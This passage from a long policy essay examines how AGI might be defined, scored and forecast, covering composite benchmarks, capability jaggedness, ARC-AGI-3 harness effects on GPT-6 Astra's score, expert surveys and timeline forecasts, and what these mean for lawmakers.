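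The framework's main weakness is that it has not yet produced results for real systems, since the paper profiles only hypothetical ones. Good tests are also scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public contest to create the missing tests when they announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from about thirty institutions, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores real models against that definition. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different mental tests and working out which abilities tend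 to be strong or weak in the same people.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognitive ability into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a score of 100 means AGI. They split each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes planning a trip under awkward constraints and working out what a shopper knows about the contents of a sealed can.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
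|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage mean that neither model could keep what it learned from one day to the next. An evaluator might test this by telling a model someone's name and asking for it the following day. Developers often work around this limitation by including a long record of earlier work with each new request. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another, which makes the system look more general than it is.

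In August 2026 the web page Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone could score Astra, since the scheme is a list of tasks that people can grade by hand. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, which would be a serious problem if a legal duty began at a particular score.

The total can also hide a complete failure in one domain. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth scores 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90 with no long-term memory would be badly impaired. Even a law that set its threshold at 95 would accept a system with only 5 points out of 10 in one domain, if it had full marks in the rest.

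The total also depends on how the domains are weighted. GPT-5 would score 50 if the three memory domains counted double, and 66 if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted double instead. It would score zero if evaluators multiplied the domain scores rather than adding them, on the theory that a mind needs all its parts.

A rough composite is still useful for tracking progress. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it scores higher under any weighting that includes at least one domain where it improved. A busy official can therefore take the rise from 27 to 57 as a sign of real improvement, though Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile alongside the composite. Many governments already use a similar composite, the consumer price index, to adjust pensions, even though its basket of goods is debatable.

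But a small error in the index changes a pension only slightly. If a law imposed all its duties at a score of 100, a small change in the weights could decide whether any of them applied. The composite is therefore better suited to planning than to triggering legal duties.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose it as a trigger, and they note that AI able to cause a pandemic or wage cyberwar could arrive before or after AGI. Two of them, Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had taken a firmer position seven months earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Alexandr Wang. They said that AGI had "no clear finish line" and that policy should focus on specific dangerous abilities.

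### Jagged capabilities

GPT-5's uneven scores are an example of jagged capabilities. The term goes back to a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants an AI assistant. The assistant improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, adds that a model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that seems almost the same.

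A teacher who sees a student solve hard calculus problems can assume the student can add, because human skills tend to build on one another. An evaluator can't safely assume this of a model, so success on a sample of tasks is weaker evidence about the tasks left out. The problem is greatest for the any-task definition, because it covers all the tasks that nobody tested.

Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task i, they subtract the human average μᵢ from the model's score xᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, a measure of how much people differ:

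zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z values across all tasks, with each value capped, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the rest. A model has a J of zero if it beats people by the same margin on every task or trails them by the same margin on every task.

Morris and colleagues' worked example uses two tests. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, a z of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z of −1.02. Its average z is 0.49 and its J is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, especially the puzzles, so its average z rose to 1.38 and its J fell to 0.91, meaning it was more capable and less jagged. Two tests cannot establish a trend, and Morris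 and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

They also defend the idea of AGI against the objection that the jaggedness of AI abilities has made it obsolete. In their view, a level of AGI describes the floor of a system's abilities, and individual strengths rise above it. A model with very poor memory and planning will struggle to do much damage, even if it is very good at mathematics. If so, regulators could treat a rising floor as a warning that dangerous abilities are becoming more likely, which would give them a reason to track generality for its own sake.

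This is plausible, but Morris and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that needs testing. They also accept that very jagged systems could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. The essay *On Jaggedness* helps explain why. A system's worst performance matters most where a single failure could be catastrophic, and its best performance matters most where a single success is enough, as in finding a new drug. A single success is also enough for an attacker who needs to get into only one computer, so the floor is a poor measure of what that attacker can do with a model.

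### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of AI tests, defines AGI by learning rather than by existing skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In ARC-AGI-3, its latest test, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan its moves. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who had no special skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. It also recorded how many actions people needed, so that a machine could not do well merely by trying everything.

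When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, OpenAI was comparing GPT-6 Astra's score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% for the new model.

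ARC Prize confirmed that score but also published a much lower one for Astra, 62.7%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The 99.9% came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

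| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Users can set how much Astra reasons before it acts, but the choice of harness could affect its score more than that setting. With the adapted harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning, while its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

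According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Both scores are legitimate, but they lead to different conclusions about AGI. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra failed to do. With the adapted harness, Astra finished nearly everything and, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

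Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone wouldn't describe what people use. They admit the odd consequence that adding a tool can make a system count as more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Also, if evaluators want to measure a system's memory for historical events but it can search the internet, they end up measuring how well it searches. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools because they want to know whether the system has the underlying ability.

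The argument for testing the whole system is stronger when the concern is safety, since a criminal will use whatever tools are available. But this complicates any law that applies to AGI, because one company may train a model and a hundred others may build products on it, each with its own harness. The same model could be part of an AGI in one product and not in another, and the company that trained it might not know. A legislature would have to decide whether the model's developer is responsible for the best harness anyone could build or only for its own.

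ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove a system was AGI, and repeated the warning when Astra came close to a full score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

Replacing a test once models have mastered it makes sense in research but is awkward in law. If a statute had made ARC-AGI-3 its test for AGI in March 2026, Astra would have nearly mastered it by early September, less than six months later, and officials would have had to treat skill at small puzzle games as general intelligence. If the statute had let officials substitute a harder test, developers could have complained that the standard kept changing, and the public could have suspected officials of changing it to suit someone.

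### Astra on everything else

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research association, compared the model with the many proposed tests for general intelligence. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) covers Alan Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, an "employment test" from computer scientist Nils Nilsson, and newer benchmarks. It concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

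The results it did find are very uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office procedures. Wu Jiangfeng, writing for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, argues that Astra does extremely well when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague.

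That reading fits the scores, but percentages from different tests are not on a common scale. AutomationBench may be hard, and a score of 41.4% is weak evidence about human-level performance unless office workers attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. This is why Burnell and colleagues insist on a human baseline for every task.

AGI Society also points out that a company's achievements can be mistaken for those of a single model. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only formalized and verified it. Someone who counts everything OpenAI's systems have done may conclude that AGI has arrived, even though no single system has done it all.

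With so many possible standards, informed people reached opposite verdicts on Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared that the model met a definition the consultancy had published 13 months before. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh was applying something close to the any-task definition. He also doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

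### Passing every test

The strict rule runs into trouble even with a system that hardly ever fails. Suppose an authority represents the any-task definition with 100 tests and requires a system to pass them all. If the system passes each test with probability 0.99, and its failures are independent of one another, the probability that it passes all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A system that is 99% reliable on every task would fail the examination almost two times out of three. With 1,000 tests, it would almost never pass. The odds are better if failures tend to occur together. A careful and versatile person's chance of passing would also fall as the number of tests grew.

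Small changes to the test rules can greatly change a system's chance of passing. If a system has a 1% chance of failing each of 100 tests, and all attempts are independent, its chance of passing every test is 37%. Allowing one retry per failed test reduces its chance of failing any given test to 0.01% and raises its chance of passing all 100 to 99%. Two authorities could therefore give the same system the same tests and reach opposite verdicts because only one allowed retries.

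A more forgiving rule is to require a system to pass most of the tests. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage used this rule for a bet at the end of 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus is a well-known skeptic of current AI, and Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on preparing for AGI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

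One might expect an ordinary adult to do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Writing a sound legal brief and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code require an expert. The other four tasks are at the limit of human ability and include writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

The lenient rule greatly helps a reliable system. One with a 90% chance at each task, again independently, would complete all ten 35% of the time but at least eight 93% of the time. The rule also means that the bet doesn't test the any-task definition. Brundage could win with a system that can follow neither a film nor a novel, while almost no human could complete eight of the tasks.

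The strict rule still applies within one of them. The last task requires a system to translate the mathematical proofs in 20 papers into a form that a computer can check, and the system must get all 20 right. A system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would have about a 36% chance of passing.

The bet is still the most practical of these schemes in one respect, because two people who disagreed about AI settled the tasks, the deadline and the pass mark before they knew the results. They barred systems built for a single task and suggested a budget of about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. They left the rest to a panel of judges acceptable to both, who could take months to decide if necessary. A contract or a statute could copy much of this, but the losing side would contest the result much harder if a billion dollars were at stake instead of $20,000.

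### Judging the definition first

Aguilera Briones's June 2026 framework, DAF-AGI, is meant to examine a definition before anyone uses it to test a machine. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, then adds questions about who wrote the definition, who profits from it and who may change it. The ratings below are for the popular idea of AGI as human-level performance on "any" or "most" tasks and for the definition in OpenAI's charter.

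| Criterion | What the definition should supply | "Any" or "most" tasks | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | A test whose result competent people would accept | Partial | Partial |
| Generality | Breadth across different domains, fixed in advance | Low | Partial |
| Autonomy | A clear position on whether the machine must set its own goals | Low | Partial |
| Reference standard | A specified comparison group or other standard | Low | Partial |
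| Stability | A rule that gives comparable results over time | Unstable | Partial |

Aguilera Briones rates the definition low for generality, even though it covers "any" task, because people who claim AGI has arrived usually choose the tasks themselves and can pick ones that suit their system. This is a fair criticism of "most tasks" and of how people use the definition in public. It is less fair to the strict version, which a developer can't satisfy by picking favorable tasks. The problem with that version is that nobody can finish testing every task a human can do.

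Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the five ratings into one number, because a total would hide the disagreements that the framework is meant to expose. A legislature can therefore use DAF-AGI to find where a definition is weak, but not to choose between a stable definition and a general one.

The framework is also designed for reaching a public verdict on whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a definition meant to trigger protective action early would need different priorities, because it should tolerate some false alarms. DAF-AGI is therefore a better guide for a contract that pays out when AGI arrives than for a safety law. A false alarm could send a very large sum to the wrong party under the contract, while under the law it might lead a developer to take a few months of unnecessary precautions.

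## Forecasts and how they change with the definition

A test can at best establish whether a machine counts as AGI today. People who write rules also want to know when such a machine might arrive. Surveys and forecasting groups have offered many dates, but two people who both forecast "human-level AI" may be predicting quite different events.

### One survey, two dates

The best evidence that wording affects forecasts is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked them in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything.

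One group of 1,714 respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", which exists when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone had adopted them, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI.

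| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do better and more cheaply | Every task | Every occupation |
| Year with a 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each person and fitted a smooth curve to them. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the event happens by year t, the group's forecast is the average of the n curves:

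F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The 50% dates are the years in which the average, F, reaches one half, so they are not the typical respondent's answer. People who think an event is centuries away can keep that average low for a long time, which may partly explain a date as late as 2116.

The 69-year gap between the two dates is hard to defend. Read literally, the definitions don't allow full automation of labor to come after HLMI, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and HLMI means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers in the 2016 round put full automation 122 years away.

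Grace and colleagues do not know why this happens, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Some may have estimated when the machines would be adopted, despite instructions not to. Before the second group answered the question about full automation, they also estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.

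The warm-up could matter a great deal, because the date depends on when the last task is automated. Someone who has just thought of an occupation that is very hard to automate has such a task in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may picture ordinary tasks. The survey can't confirm this, because the definition, the assumption about science and the warm-up all changed together. It shows that two nearly equivalent questions, each with its own preamble, produced dates decades apart, but not that swapping "task" for "occupation" would do so alone.

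The form of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents estimated probabilities for given years, and the other half estimated years for given probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% probability in 34 years and the second group's in 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' forecasts with equal weight.

A looser definition does not always produce an earlier forecast, either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" people can do now. The survey's forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060, almost the same date as the stricter HLMI wording produced in 2016 and 2022. Because different people answered in different years, this is weaker evidence than a survey that randomly assigns respondents to different definitions.

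None of these dates applies to the any-task definition, because the surveys asked about physical as well as cognitive work, and AI Impacts also required the machines to be cheaper than people. The 2023 dates also predate most of the progress described so far. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Three years later, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

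### What forecasters were predicting in 2026

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026). The update avoids the term AGI and forecasts two other events. The first is the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027.

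The second event is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that it arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, but a system could do every office job without beating the top expert in each field, because most office jobs don't require that level of skill.

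Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one will be devised. In the second half of 2026, the median date was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. Each question lists criteria that a single system must meet. According to a copy of the second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test, with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to try to tell it from a person. It must also do well on exam questions from many subjects and on programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

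The model car requirement makes this a different event from meeting the any-task definition, which leaves out physical work. A system could do every cognitive task a person can do and still fail the model car test. The list for weakly general AI is easier but also has some odd requirements. It includes an old video game and the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, and the system must have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. A developer that trains on much of the internet may find it hard to show that its model stayed under that limit, however good the model is at mathematics. The forecast date therefore partly reflects guesses about whether anyone will build and test a system that fits the rules.

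The Forecasting Research Institute took another approach with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at forecasting. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the panel prefers specific, testable questions, such as when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips, to vague claims about AGI. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, in 2026, that did ask about AGI timelines.

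Answers to a precise question can still mislead if people report them loosely. The panel's survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, the last of which included AI that writes prize-worthy novels. It asked each expert what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording after critics objected.

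Croxton reported in November, in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave his own odds for SAR in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

| Event | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
| SAR: AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Probably in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: trend projections, a model and judgment |
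| SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz: personal judgment |
| TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues: as above |
| Superintelligent AI | Possibly as soon as 2027 | Croxton: experts' views in a news report |
| Weakly general AI: one system meets the easier list | September 2027 (middle half of forecasts: September 2026 to November 2029) | Metaculus: about 1,800 forecasters |
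| General AI: one system meets the harder list | November 2030 (middle half: March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters |
| First superintelligent AI | 28 months after weakly general AI (middle half: 8 to 117 months) | Metaculus: 357 forecasters |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040; happened in 2026 | Murphy and colleagues: median of an expert panel, 2025 |

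A newspaper could call almost any row of this table, except the last, a forecast of AGI. Two of the dates come from the same website and similar numbers of forecasters, but they are three years apart because their criteria differ.

### Disagreement about the same event

Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement about dates, but much would remain. The expert panel measures this remaining disagreement most directly, because all its members answer the same specific questions. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts, so the experts would still be unsure even if they all agreed.

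A single group can also get different dates for one event. Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, restricted to cases that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Projection from the productivity gain that comes with each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
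| Projection of how much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Projection of how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |

These dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. The biggest influence on the forecast was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. If METR's estimate is wrong, several of the dates will be wrong too.

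METR's report quickly changed the group's views. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were slightly earlier than before and that they felt somewhat more confident. At the time, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably come in 2027. Even the fastest version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from the report.

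In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's evidence but not the conclusion about TED-AI. Tadepalli points out that METR studied how far AI has automated AI research, which is only weak evidence of how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts in every other field. That step may depend on collecting data outside AI research, where experiments and feedback can be slow. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains a good part of the acceleration.

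This is a disagreement about the world, and a single forecast of "AGI" would have hidden it. Two people could agree that AI will take over AI research in 2027 but differ by ten years on when it will take over law or medicine. This matters for regulation because a government worried about runaway research needs to watch for the first event, while one worried about employment cares much more about the second.

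Forecast dates for a fixed event also change over time, sometimes moving later and sometimes earlier. The median for general AI on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025. By February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and later that year it was November 2030. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project also moved in both directions. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his dates later. A few months after that, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

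Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a legislator who fixed a date in law in February 2026 would have been using a very different forecast from one who waited until November.

Past forecasts suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. The essay *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which argues for acting soon, gives an example of the superforecasters' errors. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical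 Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one that July.

The most aggressive forecasters erred the other way and overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Eighteen months is a short record, and someone who was right about mathematics in 2025 may be wrong about automated research in 2027. Still, this scoring was possible only because forecasters had predicted specific scores and medals rather than just "AGI".

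### What a date is worth to a rule-maker

Lawmaking is slow compared with the timelines in many of these forecasts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years later. California's law on frontier AI took effect only about a year after it was introduced.

Suppose legislators introduce a bill at time s and it takes a period L to come into force. If F(t) is again the probability that the event has happened by time t, the chance that the law arrives too late is:

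P(too late) = F(s + L)

A bill introduced in December 2026 would become law around the end of 2027 at California's pace, or in the spring of 2031 at the EU's. Metaculus forecasters give general AI a 25% chance of arriving before late March 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving before November 2030. On those forecasts, the chance that general AI arrives before the law is less than 25% at California's pace and more than 50% at the EU's. On Lifland and colleagues' figures for TED-AI, even the faster law could easily be late. If legislators began only after such AI arrived, the law would be late by the full L.

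The event in the forecast may also be the wrong one for judging whether a law comes too late. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date on which an AI system gains some ability, the date on which it affects the physical world, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. Most published forecasts concern ability, because it is the easiest of the three to define. A law that comes after the system gains the ability but before the point of no return is late by such a forecast but may still be useful.

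How much a forecast date matters depends on what a government would use it for. Suppose, with invented figures, that some preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if the event happened within five years. The preparation is worth its cost if the chance of the event is above 1%, so it hardly matters whether the chance is 10% or 60%. A pause in development that cost $50 billion and prevented the same harm would be worth its cost only if the chance were above 50%, so the decision would depend heavily on whose forecast the government believed. Disagreement about dates is therefore a poor reason to delay cheap measures, such as hiring experts or requiring companies to report on their models. It is a much better reason to hesitate over expensive measures, though a large enough harm would justify even those at low odds.

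Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made this argument informally to Fortune (2025). He accepted that company leaders might be too optimistic about when AGI will arrive. But he said that if there were some chance of aliens arriving by 2030, or of another giant pandemic, "we'd put some time into planning for it". He also admitted that politicians and the public tend to hear such talk as science fiction.

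Planning for one date is risky. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. RAND, an American research organization, takes a similar position in a strategy summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, for instance on emergency plans and ways to verify international agreements. Those measures would be useful under most of the forecasts in the table, which is an advantage over a rule that takes effect only when somebody announces AGI.

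### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trying to predict when AGI will arrive is misguided. In *AGI is not a milestone*, written when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, they argue that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal because nobody could doubt that it had worked and because it had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI has neither property, and that its economic effects will come only after other people develop products, train workers and reorganize companies. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread for these reasons. They also don't expect the first country to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage, because knowledge of how to build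 models spreads quickly and how well a country uses them matters more.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears of catastrophe by distinguishing an AI system's intrinsic capability to do tasks from its power to change the world, which depends on what people allow it to do. For example, a model may be able to design an experiment, but somebody has to let it order the materials. They conclude that people can keep AI under oversight however capable it is, with the help of regulation where business incentives are too weak.

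They also object to each main way of defining AGI. Like LawAI, they point out that nobody can apply a definition based on economic impact until the technology has spread. A definition based on humanlike inner workings is very hard to test, and one based on benchmark scores encourages developers to optimize for the scores. They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect, when the label is of little use as a warning.

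The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for productivity and employment but weaker for harms that need only one user. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers does not have to wait for hospitals to retrain their staff. The distinction between capability and power helps here because it directs attention to who has access to a model, but it relies on the assumption that the people who grant access will be careful. These points do not make AGI a useful milestone, since the criminal's model may be far from general.

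The hardest test of their view is AI that speeds up AI research, a case they left open. They doubted that it could do so without limit, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habits would get in the way. But they acknowledged that they could be wrong and called for early warning of self-improvement. They also noted that AGI and self-improvement could each come without the other. Some signs of the kind they wanted to watch for have since appeared. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. An AI company can use its own models immediately, so adoption there need not take decades.

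*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. People can dispute how fast progress is, but they don't have to decide whether Claude can do everything a person can.

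Those who expect very short timelines want governments to act at once. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported such a warning from AI pioneers and executives in September. GovAI wants heads of government to prepare for the possibility that automated research will compress years of progress into months. These calls for early action are a serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government that waits for visible economic effects could miss the period when research speeds up. But the argument for preparing doesn't depend on using the term AGI, and the two sides agree more about what to watch than their forecasts suggest.

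Better forecasts would not settle the two sides' disagreement over which target to use. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the answers don't bear on whether a law should wait until then. To choose a target, a legislature needs to know which harms come with it and which come earlier. Even if the expert panel had predicted the exact day of the first AI proof of a Millennium Prize problem, a regulator would still not have known how to respond.

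## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

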